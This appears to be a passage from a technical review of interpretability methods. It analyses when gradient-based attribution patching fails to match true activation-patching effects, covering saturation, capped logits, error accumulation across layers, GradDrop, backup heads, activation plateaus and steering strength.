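$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i u_i^\top g_i$$

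If we replace the output at every token with the same mean vector $m$, the linear estimate of the change in loss is

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot (m - h_i) = (m - b)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} - \Big\langle W, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. At a minimum, both terms are zero. McCann's explanation therefore holds for this kind of experiment, in which every token gets the same replacement and the metric is the average training loss. The individual slopes needn't be small, but they cancel in the sum, and on a small sample of text only noise remains.

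McCann's second test fits this account. In a trained Pythia-70M, replacing the output of each of the six layers with its mean raised the loss by 5.1 to 6.0, while the linear estimates were between 0.01 and 0.37. The correlation between the estimates and the actual increases was 0.05, which means little for six effects of nearly equal size. The stronger evidence is that the estimates were too small by factors of about 15 to 500. Saturation of the output softmax can't explain this, because the base loss of 3.13 corresponds to a typical probability of only 4% for the correct token.

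The bracket models have no bias terms, so only the second term of the formula has to vanish in them. But their output softmax is saturated. Their average loss was between 0.00017 and 0.00044, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.96% to 99.98% for the correct answer. The slope of the log probability with respect to the correct logit is therefore roughly 0.0002 to 0.0004. In one of these models, replacing a single head's output with its mean raised the loss by 23. An estimate based on such a small slope could not be expected to predict that increase. Using a logit difference as the metric would have removed this part of the problem.

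The evidence supports a narrower rule than McCann's recommendation to use integrated gradients as the default for checking patch effects in any fully trained model. When a researcher patches between two particular prompts, each token gets its own replacement value, and the cancellation in the formula no longer applies. Zhang and Wang also studied trained models, with log probability as the metric, and found low errors for post-activation neurons.

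### Capped logits

In some models, the logit difference still contains a nonlinear step. Google's Gemma 2 applies soft-capping to its logits before the softmax, which keeps them within a fixed range:

$$\tilde{y}_k = c \tanh\!\Big(\frac{y_k}{c}\Big)$$

The capped logit $\tilde{y}_k$ lies between $-c$ and $c$, and its slope with respect to $y_k$ is $1 - \tanh^2(y_k/c)$. Small logits pass through almost unchanged, while large ones saturate. With $c = 30$, raising a logit from 20 to 25 raises the capped value by 2.98, whereas a linear estimate using the slope at 20 gives 3.30.

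The cap also means that adding the same amount to two logits changes the difference between them. Suppose the logits of two names are 30 and 20 before the cap, which gives a capped difference of 5.36. Adding 5 to both leaves the uncapped difference at 10 but reduces the capped difference to 4.23. A mechanism that raises the logits of all names equally would therefore appear to weaken the model's preference between them.

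*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that capping the logits can make the gradient of the logit difference between two fixed answers change direction in the final residual stream from prompt to prompt, because each answer's contribution to the gradient depends on how close its logit is to the limit. Without a cap, the gradient points in almost the same direction on every prompt.

A researcher can avoid this by measuring the logit difference before the cap. Soft-capping doesn't change which token has the highest logit, but the uncapped difference doesn't equal the difference between the model's output log probabilities.

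## How errors build up through the layers

The effect of a patch in an early layer can pass through dozens of nonlinear steps before it reaches the metric. For example, attribution patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small far too low on the John and Mary task. On the longest route to the logits, this head's output passes through 38 nonlinear steps: a LayerNorm and a GELU in its own layer, five steps in each of the seven later layers (5 to 11), and the final LayerNorm. On the shortest route, straight along the residual stream, it passes through only the final LayerNorm. A linear estimate replaces each nonlinear step with its slope in the base run, so the estimate's total error depends on how the errors from the individual steps combine.

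### The curvature of a composition

Take two steps in a row, $u = g(a)$ and then $M = f(u)$. The chain rule gives the slope, and differentiating again gives the curvature:

$$M' = f'(u)\,g'(a), \qquad M'' = f''(u)\,g'(a)^2 + f'(u)\,g''(a)$$

The later step's curvature contributes an error proportional to the square of the earlier step's slope, $g'$. This is because the earlier step multiplies the change by $g'$ before passing it on, and the error from curvature grows with the square of the change.

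Suppose the first function is $g(a) = sa + a^2/2$ and the second is $f(u) = u + u^2/2$. Both have a curvature of 1, and at zero their slopes are $s$ and 1. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 from $a = 0$ when only $s$ varies.

| Slope $s$ of the first step | Curvature from the first step | Curvature from the second step | Error removed by computing the first step exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
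| 4 | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 | 92% |

The step next to the patch causes almost none of the error in the first row and almost all of it in the second, although its curvature is the same in both.

For a longer chain of steps $f_1, \dots, f_n$, it helps to divide the curvature by the slope, because half of this ratio times the length of the step is the leading relative error:

$$\frac{M''}{M'} = \sum_k \frac{f_k''}{f_k'} \prod_{j<k} f_j'$$

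Each step contributes the ratio of its curvature to its slope, multiplied by how much earlier steps have stretched the change. These contributions can have opposite signs and cancel, so a long chain isn't necessarily worse than a short one. For example, taking an exponential and then a logarithm is exactly linear, although both functions are curved.

A transformer is more complicated because its activations are vectors and a change can take many routes. The head in the example has 15 attention and MLP blocks after it, and its output can pass through or skip each one, which gives 32,768 routes. Routes can also interact. For example, one may change a later head's attention weights while another changes its values, which adds mixed second derivatives to the sum. Zhang and Wang note that such terms can grow multiplicatively with depth, so they don't state an error bound for the whole network.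 They add up the curvature layer by layer only as an informal guide to how error varies with depth.

### Measured error rates

Zhang and Wang measured the uncorrected error of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects on the log probability of the correct next token, averaged the absolute errors in the estimated effects, and divided the result by the range of the true effects. For example, if the true effects ran from −1 to 3, an average error of 2 would count as 50%.

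| Model | Layers | John and Mary | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 18% | 44% | |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 15% | | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | | | 61% |

Greater-Than uses the prompts about the years of a war. The researchers replaced one token with a random one for this task and for factual recall, and swapped the names for the John and Mary task.

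The deepest models in the table don't have the largest errors, as we would expect if errors simply accumulated from layer to layer. GPT-2 small has fewer than half as many layers as Gemma-2-2B, but its error on Greater-Than is six times as large. The task seems to matter more than depth, since factual recall has the largest error in every model tested on it.

These errors are also much larger than the same paper's median errors of 4–7% for attention heads. The two measures have different denominators, but the gap probably arises mainly because most heads have little effect on any one prompt. The few heads that matter most have the least typical estimates.

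Estimates of effects can be far off in size and still rank the effects fairly well. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52%, yet the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.72, the highest that Zhang and Wang report. On the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, the error was smaller, at 22%, but $\tau$ was only 0.35.

### Local and network-level curvature

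Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error arises after the patched component. To support this, they compute the curvature term for the whole network, so the term includes every step between the patch and the metric.

The table splits up the effect of head 11 in layer 4. The figures summarise 50 John and Mary prompts.

| Part of the effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 0.174 |
| Curvature term | 0.230 |
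| Remainder | 0.361 |
| True effect | 0.765 |

The curvature term is larger than the linear estimate, but the remainder is larger still, so this head doesn't fit the paper's description of curvature as the dominant part of the error. The John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, where adding the curvature term more than doubles the top-five error, doesn't fit it either.

Zhang and Wang compared the network with the local nonlinearity by measuring the metric's second derivative with respect to each neuron's pre-activation. Across three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's own second derivative.

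This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the later network. Suppose every step after a neuron were linear, with a slope $w$ from the neuron's output to the metric. The metric's second derivative would then be $w\,g''(z)$, where $g$ is the activation function. All the curvature would be local, yet the ratio between the two measurements would be $|w|$, which could take any value. Variation in $w$ between neurons could also explain why the two measurements are almost uncorrelated, and $w$ is the factor missing from the paper's failed local correction. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't fit the result well either. The argument is that most of the path after the neuron is linear and therefore adds little curvature. That would be a reason to expect a small network-level second derivative, but the measured one is up to 66 times as large as the local one.

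### Whether local fixes can work

One of the paper's tests suggests that it is too strong to call earlier corrections "structurally incomplete" because they only address local nonlinearities. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the median error for attention heads by about a third, from 4.4% to 2.9%, with about the same compute as plain attribution patching. GIM, which also changes how gradients pass through the softmax, reduced it to 2.6%. Adding the whole network's curvature reduced it to 1.0%.

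Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* because there was no official code, and they patched the heads' outputs. The original query-key fix doesn't affect estimates for head outputs, because the head's softmax comes before the patch. Their version changes the softmax's backward pass, so at least part of the gain probably comes from better treatment of the softmax in later heads. This makes the contrast between local and downstream errors less clear. The downstream network consists of local nonlinear steps, so correcting one kind of step wherever it occurs can reduce the error that builds up.

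The median may also overstate how well such fixes work. On the five largest effects, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. That comparison did not include AtP\*.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that correcting only the first step after the patch can leave most of the error. How much remains depends on what is patched. Computing the first step exactly greatly reduces the error for neurons, queries and keys. But a head's output goes straight into the residual stream, so there is no single first step to correct.

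### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score, which compares the curvature term with the linear estimate, on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The score's rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. They recommend treating estimates with a score above 0.3 as suspect. This threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

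These rates imply that about 160 of every 1,000 estimates were wrong by more than half. The score would flag 400 estimates, including about 144 of the bad ones, and miss the other 16 or so. A researcher would therefore check many good estimates but miss few bad ones. Head 11 in layer 4 scores 1.32, well above the threshold.

The share of components that the score flags depends on which components are tested. In a separate test at the same threshold, it flagged only 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. The difference for Pythia-410M probably comes from a different mix of components, since pre-activations have much larger errors than attention heads.

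The score is also less accurate when the patch is very small. Zhang and Wang measure its accuracy as the probability that a bad estimate gets a higher score than a good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.70 across the 3,600 measurements. When they divided components into quarters by step length, it was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the shortest steps.

The scores also show where errors are concentrated. Among the heads with the largest effects on the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, the score is highest in layers 11–15 of 24, which contribute most to the task. If the score depended only on the number of remaining steps, it would be highest in the first layers.

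Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$, the limit on how fast the curvature can change along a patch, for every head in GPT-2 small. The median fell from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.0001 in layer 11, as we would expect if shorter paths to the output are smoother. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, only occasional spikes.

### Cancellation between routes

Even small errors can make an estimate of a component's total effect badly wrong if its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. The direct effect is usually easy to estimate because it involves few nonlinear steps. The table shows what happens if the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large.

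| Direct effect | Indirect effect | True total | Estimated total | Error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 3% |
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |

In the last row, the estimate is ten times too small even though no individual step is saturated or badly approximated. A relative error of $\varepsilon$ in the indirect effect $N$ becomes a relative error of $\varepsilon N / I$ in the total effect $I$. A component like this can still be important, because an effect of 0.10 may be large compared with those of most other components.

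### GradDrop

To find these false negatives, Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop, the second correction in AtP\*. It disrupts the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass:

1. Set the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which has the same effect as holding that contribution at its base-run value.
2. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component with this altered gradient.
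3. Repeat for each of the $L$ layers, add up the absolute values of each component's estimates, and divide by $L - 1$.

The divisor is $L - 1$ because dropping the component's own layer removes its whole effect and leaves an estimate of zero.

If the component in the last row of the table is in a 24-layer model and its indirect effect passes through a single later layer, dropping that later layer leaves an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer leaves zero, and dropping any of the other 22 layers leaves 0.01. The result is $1.22 / 23 \approx 0.053$, about five times the ordinary estimate but only half the true effect. GradDrop therefore moves the component up the ranking without measuring its effect accurately.

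GradDrop is unlikely to create many new false negatives. If only $k$ later layers affect a component's estimate, it keeps at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ of that estimate, or 87% when $k=3$ and $L=24$. It could inflate some estimates, but Kramár and colleagues consider a large increase unlikely unless cancellation is heavy.

They tested GradDrop on MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. It substantially improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means the indirect effect offsets most of the direct one. Two of the highlighted neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a 23% error in the indirect effect is enough to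 reduce the first neuron's estimate to zero, and a 9% error is enough for the second.

A third highlighted neuron had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect. Two indirect routes may cancel each other in that case, but the ratio can't show this. The direct evidence for the explanation therefore comes from only two neurons on one pair of prompts.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute. It is also less useful when results are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the exact prompts. If attribution patching misses a component on one prompt pair, it usually finds that component on others.

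### Backup heads

Backup heads cancel some of the error, in addition to what LayerNorm's rescaling cancels. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the heads that usually copy the right name are disabled, backup heads copy it instead.

A backup head's response is often nonlinear because it depends on the attention softmax. Suppose the main head contributes $t$ to the logit difference, with $t = 1$ in the base run and $t = 0$ after its removal. A backup head adds up to 0.9, switching on around a threshold $c$:

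$$M(t) = t + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{10(t - c)}}$$

| Threshold $c$ | State of the backup head in the base run | True effect of removal | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost off | −0.11 | −0.94 |
| 1 | Half on | −0.55 | +1.25 |

In the first row, the backup head makes up for nearly 90% of the loss, but its slope in the base run is close to zero, so the linear estimate leaves out most of the compensation and is about eight times too large. In the second row, the backup head is at the steepest part of its curve, so the estimated compensation is too large and the overall estimate has the wrong sign.

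The estimate in the first row predicts the patch's effect poorly, but it is close to the main head's direct effect of −1. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching can rank a component low when later components compensate for it. GradDrop should help somewhat, since one of its estimates leaves out the compensating layer. However, calculating the direct effect of every component takes little compute, so a researcher who wants it doesn't need an approximation.

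### A comparison of two robot models

Linear estimates can work well in one network and fail in another, even in the same experiment. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared two robot-control models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$. In both, a vision-language model processes camera images and a written instruction, and a second transformer, the action expert, uses the result to generate the robot's movements.

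The researchers sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded robot demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "right" for "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and leaving the instruction empty. The base run used the altered instruction and the source run used the original. They patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the action expert and used the squared error of the model's prediction as the metric. They then ran exact patches for some of the layers and compared the results.

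| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For GR00T N1.7, Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the estimates are close to the true effects in size as well as rank, but a correlation can't establish this, because it would be the same if every estimate were half the true effect. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the worst failures were estimates with the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35.

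Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors accumulate in $\pi_{0.5}$ over the many steps between an early layer and the output. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates work in GR00T N1.7's action expert, which has 32 layers. The evidence from $\pi_{0.5}$ is also mixed. The paper describes the early layers as the worst overall, but for changes other than reversed directions it reports good agreement in early layers and increasing underestimates in later ones.

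The metric is another possible cause. If the base run's prediction misses the target by $e$ and a patch changes the prediction by $\varepsilon$, the squared error changes by

$$\lVert e + \varepsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = 2\,e \cdot \varepsilon + \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

The linear estimate captures only the first term, which is small when the prediction is already good. This may well apply to $\pi_{0.5}$, which is less sensitive to changes in the instruction. But the second term is never negative, so if the network were linear, the true effect could not be lower than the estimate. The true effect was much lower for reversed directions, so the metric can't explain those errors. They fit better with the paper's other suggestion, a threshold or saturation effect inside the network.

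Differences in attention may also make $\pi_{0.5}$ harder to approximate linearly than GR00T N1.7. In GR00T N1.7, every second layer of the action expert attends only to the output of the vision-language model. A patch in the action expert can change only the queries in those layers, so changes in attention weights can't interact with changes in values. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the action expert and the vision-language model share their attention layers, so a patch can change queries, keys and values together. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat their own architectural explanation of the models' different responses to language as a hypothesis.

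Numerical precision could matter too, because the researchers ran both models at their default precision, which can be too coarse for very small gradients. Zhang and Wang computed all gradients in 32-bit precision. Repeating the $\pi_{0.5}$ measurements in 32-bit precision, with a metric that is linear in the prediction, would rule out two of these causes. If the sign errors remained, applying only a fraction of each patch would show whether the estimates become accurate for smaller steps.

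## How large a change the approximation can bear

Any smooth network is nearly linear for a small enough step. Whether an intervention counts as small depends on its length relative to the residual stream, because every block normalises the stream before using it. Adding a vector of length 10 makes a big difference to a stream of length 20 and very little to one of length 1,000. We can therefore measure the size of an intervention as

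$$r = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $x$ is the stream in the base run and $\delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to it. Rotating the stream by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length gives $r = 2\sin(\theta/2)$.

### Ordering the common interventions

As a rough estimate, suppose again that the outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers are all equal in length and at right angles to one another. By the end, the stream is $\sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$ times as long as a single output.

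| Intervention near the end of the network | Size $r$ |
|---|---|
| Changing one neuron | Usually well below 0.08 |
| Setting one head's output to zero | 0.08 |
| Replacing one head's output with an unrelated one | 0.11 |
| Setting all 12 heads in a layer to zero | 0.28 |
| Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ | $\alpha \lVert v \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, as the researcher chooses |
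| Setting the whole stream to zero | 1 |
| Replacing the whole stream with an unrelated one | 1.41 |

Patches between well-matched prompts are smaller than this. If a head's outputs in the two runs differ by 10°, patching the output has an $r$ of about 0.014, while setting it to zero (zero ablation) has an $r$ nearly six times as large.

The same component also makes up a larger share of the stream in early layers. If we count GPT-2's two embeddings as outputs of the same length, the first MLP layer provides one of only 15 vectors in the stream, and removing it gives an $r$ of 0.26 instead of 0.08.

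### Nanda's comparison in GPT-2 small

Nanda plotted the estimates from attribution patching against the true effects from activation patching on the John and Mary task. The two agreed well for attention heads and their parts, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. The estimates for the residual stream were poor, but a map of them still showed roughly where the information moved. The estimates for heads recovered the broad outline of the known circuit.

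He attributes the poor results mainly to relative size, since a whole stream or an early layer's output is a large part of what the next LayerNorm receives. He adds a separate reason for the first MLP layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, and later layers seem to use the first MLP's output in place of the token's embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so training did not require the network to respond smoothly to points between them.

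Nanda expected the method to work best near the end of a circuit and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. He expected it to fail for patches to the embeddings and for circuits that depend on a few MLP layers. He called these guesses "wild speculations" based on limited evidence.

Zhang and Wang found median errors in GPT-2 small of about 5% for heads and 42% for the whole residual stream, which confirms the two ends of this ordering. Nanda's results for queries, keys and whole layers look too favourable, given the false negatives in Pythia models and the 46% error for MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. His emphasis on LayerNorm is also poorly supported, since removing LayerNorm didn't improve the estimates for the residual stream.

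### Activation plateaus

A comparison of a patch's estimated and true effects uses only the original and patched activations. Other experiments change an activation gradually and record the output along the way.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream before the second layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, at the last token of 10-token text samples. They measured the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.68. They called this flat region an activation plateau, and found none when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

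The flat start is partly due to the metric. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so even if the logits were linear in the angle, the divergence at 10° would be only about a sixteenth of its value at 40°. The comparison with random vectors is better evidence, because the metric is the same for both.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided this problem by measuring the ordinary distance between final-layer activations, which grows in proportion to the step if the network is linear. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of prompts, they moved the last token's residual stream after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's.

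The response depended on the prompts:

- With "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or "dust", the distance grew almost linearly in Qwen2-0.5B.
- With "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the distance stayed nearly flat, jumped partway along and then levelled off again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions had a similar shape.

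The two prompts in each pair differ by a single word, so changing only one detail of a prompt doesn't guarantee a linear response. The difference between the pairs seems to be whether the new word changes what should come next. This contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

The researchers call the flat areas stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. In Qwen2-1.5B, starting from the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a jump. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

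### How plateaus form

Plateaus build up gradually over many layers. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large were flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Small effects in each layer can produce this pattern. For example, if each layer shrinks differences by 20% on a plateau and stretches them by 30% at its edge, then after ten layers the differences on the plateau are 11% of their original size, while those at the edge are almost 14 times their original size.

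They also froze each type of block at its average output over the path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLP layers removed the plateaus. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The overall size of the MLP layers' slopes peaked at the edge of the plateau, where many neurons also switched on or off. Because the path changed only the last token, the experiment is weaker evidence about patches that shift attention at many later positions.

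Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for the same structure in three newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B). They moved activations around circles centred on zero, which kept their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a group of layers changed. The output changed slowly near real activations and fastest at about 90° from them.

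A fast-changing barrier usually separated two unrelated real activations on a circle through both. Pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics had no such barrier and lay in a single slow-changing region. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a probability of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model. Replacing the whole stream with one from an unrelated prompt therefore usually crosses a barrier.

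Researchers don't yet know why models have plateaus. One theory is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other and each layer has to remove some of the interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that plateaus could also be a learned robustness unrelated to this kind of error correction. A linear estimate has the same problem under either explanation.

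### A gradient taken on a plateau

Suppose the metric rises from 0 to 1 along a patch, with plateaus at both ends and a jump in the middle:

$$M(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(t - 0.5)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of the step completed. We chose the steepness of 20 only for illustration.

| Share of the step | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
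| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |

Over the first quarter of the step, the estimate is wrong by a large factor, but the error hardly matters because the estimated and true effects are both tiny. Once the patch passes the jump, the estimate misses almost the whole effect.

Swapping the runs or adding the curvature term doesn't help much here, as with other curves that are flat at both ends. Using the gradient at the midpoint also fails, because the slope there is 5, which would make the estimate five times too large.

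Measurements of real patches suggest that jumps this sharp are uncommon between matched prompts. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, the midpoint estimates for whole-stream patches were close to the true effects. If most of those patches had crossed a sharp jump near the middle, the estimates would have been much too large. However, the models were small, and jumps are sharper in larger models, so the result may not hold for those.

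A plateau also isn't equally wide in every direction, which limits how much $r$ alone can predict.

### Direction matters as well as size

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far they could rotate an early activation before the output changed by a set amount. They compared directions that probably correspond to features, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she", with mixtures of two such directions. Measured by KL divergence, the output change was up to about 70 times as large for the most sensitive directions as for the least sensitive ones.

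A linear network gives a simple prediction for the mixtures. If a step $v$ changes the output by $Jv$, the squared size of the change is $v^\top J^\top J v$, which is a quadratic function of $v$. The steps along two directions that produce the same amount of change then form an ellipse. The researchers fitted a more general curve, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the parts of the step along each direction and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the distances needed along each direction alone:

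$$\left(\frac{c_1}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{c_2}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

An ellipse has $p = 2$. When $p$ is higher, a step along a mixture of the two directions has to be longer than a step along either one alone.

| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions found by maximising the response | 2.21 |
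| Differences between random activations | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models. The control with differences between random activations tests for a problem in the earlier work. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that directions between real activations were unusually sensitive, but later added a note expressing less confidence in that finding. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that a better baseline could explain much of the difference in sensitivity.

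The deviation from an ellipse is small. With $p = 2.42$, a step along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 6% longer than a step along either one alone. The flat start and sudden jump are a much larger problem for a linear estimate. A value of $p$ near 2 doesn't show that the network is linear, because the output can still have a plateau in every direction.

### Steering strength

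Researchers who steer a model by adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream choose the strength $\alpha$, so steering is a convenient way to test how the output varies with the size of a change.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, first analysed a simplified model in which the logits are exactly linear in $\alpha$. If $m_k$ is the rate at which steering raises the logit of token $k$, the token's probability changes at the rate

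$$\frac{dp_k}{d\alpha} = p_k\,(m_k - \bar m), \qquad \bar m = \sum_r p_r m_r$$

A token becomes more likely as long as its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average. That average increases with $\alpha$, because probability moves to the tokens with the fastest-rising logits. Most tokens therefore become more likely up to a point and then less likely.

Suppose three tokens start with logits of 0, 3 and 4, which rise by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of $\alpha$. The table shows values for the second token.

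| $\alpha$ | Probability | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | | |
| 2 | 0.58 | +0.31 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.15 | +0.94 |

At $\alpha = 5$, the linear estimate has the wrong sign even though everything before the output softmax is linear. A linear estimate of the logit difference between the second and third tokens would be exact at every $\alpha$.

They then steered eleven real language models. For concepts such as joy and evil, most related tokens rose and fell in this way, while a few kept rising. A second model judged whether sampled answers expressed the concept. The share judged to do so mostly followed an S-shaped curve, though at some steering strengths the steered model produced mainly punctuation.

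The loss on ordinary text was U-shaped around $\alpha = 0$ and levelled off for very strong steering. The simplified model predicts its training data perfectly, so its loss is at a minimum when $\alpha = 0$. A linear estimate would therefore predict no damage from steering, but the actual damage at first grows with $\alpha^2$.

The levelling off comes from the final normalisation. As $\alpha$ grows, the steering vector makes up almost the whole stream, and the logits approach

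$$y(\alpha) \to \mathrm{LN}(v)\,W_U$$

whatever the prompt was. A logit difference therefore levels off too, while its linear estimate keeps growing. If $v$ is at right angles to the stream, the estimate of its direct contribution to the logits is 41% too high at $r = 1$ and more than three times too high at $r = 3$.

The depth of the steering also matters. In Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering factual concepts had no effect at layer 15 but worked at layer 22, where the model's output can be read almost linearly from the stream. Relative size doesn't explain every difference between layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering to the length of the stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The output lost coherence at layer 24. The paper attributes this to a push 2.5 times as strong,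 but the stream was also 2.5 times as long, so $r$ was the same.

Researchers often summarise a steering curve with a single slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and calls its slope the steerability score. This slope can differ from the gradient at zero. If the logit difference were $\alpha^3$, for example, the gradient at zero would be 0 and the score would be 1.75. A high score therefore shows that steering works over that range, but the gradient at zero may not have predicted the effect.

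Finlayson and colleagues interpret steering as moving activations from one slow-changing region to another. To steer Llama 3 8B Instruct from English to Chinese, they chose a separate strength for each activation, so that the activation landed in the region for Chinese. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones. The improvement suggests that the right strength depends on the starting point, and a single slope can't capture that dependence.

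### Linear maps for facts

The estimates so far use a gradient from a single prompt. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether an average of such gradients could describe how a model recalls a whole type of fact, such as which country a city is in. They took the vector $s$ for the subject at a middle layer and approximated the final vector $o$, from which the model predicts the answer, as

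$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of slopes) of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged over a few example subjects. The averaged slopes underestimated the change from one subject to another, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1. We would expect the slopes at real activations to be too small if those activations lie on plateaus, though normalisation could also contribute.

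"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear map for each of 47 relations. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The paper also used the inverse of the map to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, and these edits often worked.

The result shows that a linear map can sometimes describe a large change, from one subject to another, but it doesn't validate the unscaled gradient. The test also checks only whether the top answer matches, so a map can pass while predicting the wrong size of change.

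### Linear maps between layers

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) make a different claim about linearity. They collected the residual stream before and after each layer for many tokens and found the linear map that best predicted the output from the input. The fit scored about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The score fell when they subtracted the residual connection and tried to predict only what the layer had added.

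A high score is easy to reach because each layer passes on its input and adds a relatively short vector. If that vector is a tenth as long as the stream, copying the input leaves a squared error of about 1%, for a score of about 0.99, even though the copy misses everything the layer computed.

The fit also describes how residual streams vary across ordinary text, while an intervention can produce a stream that no text would produce. Attribution patching needs the slope at one input, which a map fitted to many inputs doesn't provide. Such a map could fit a layer closely even if the layer contained a neuron that switches on halfway through a patch.

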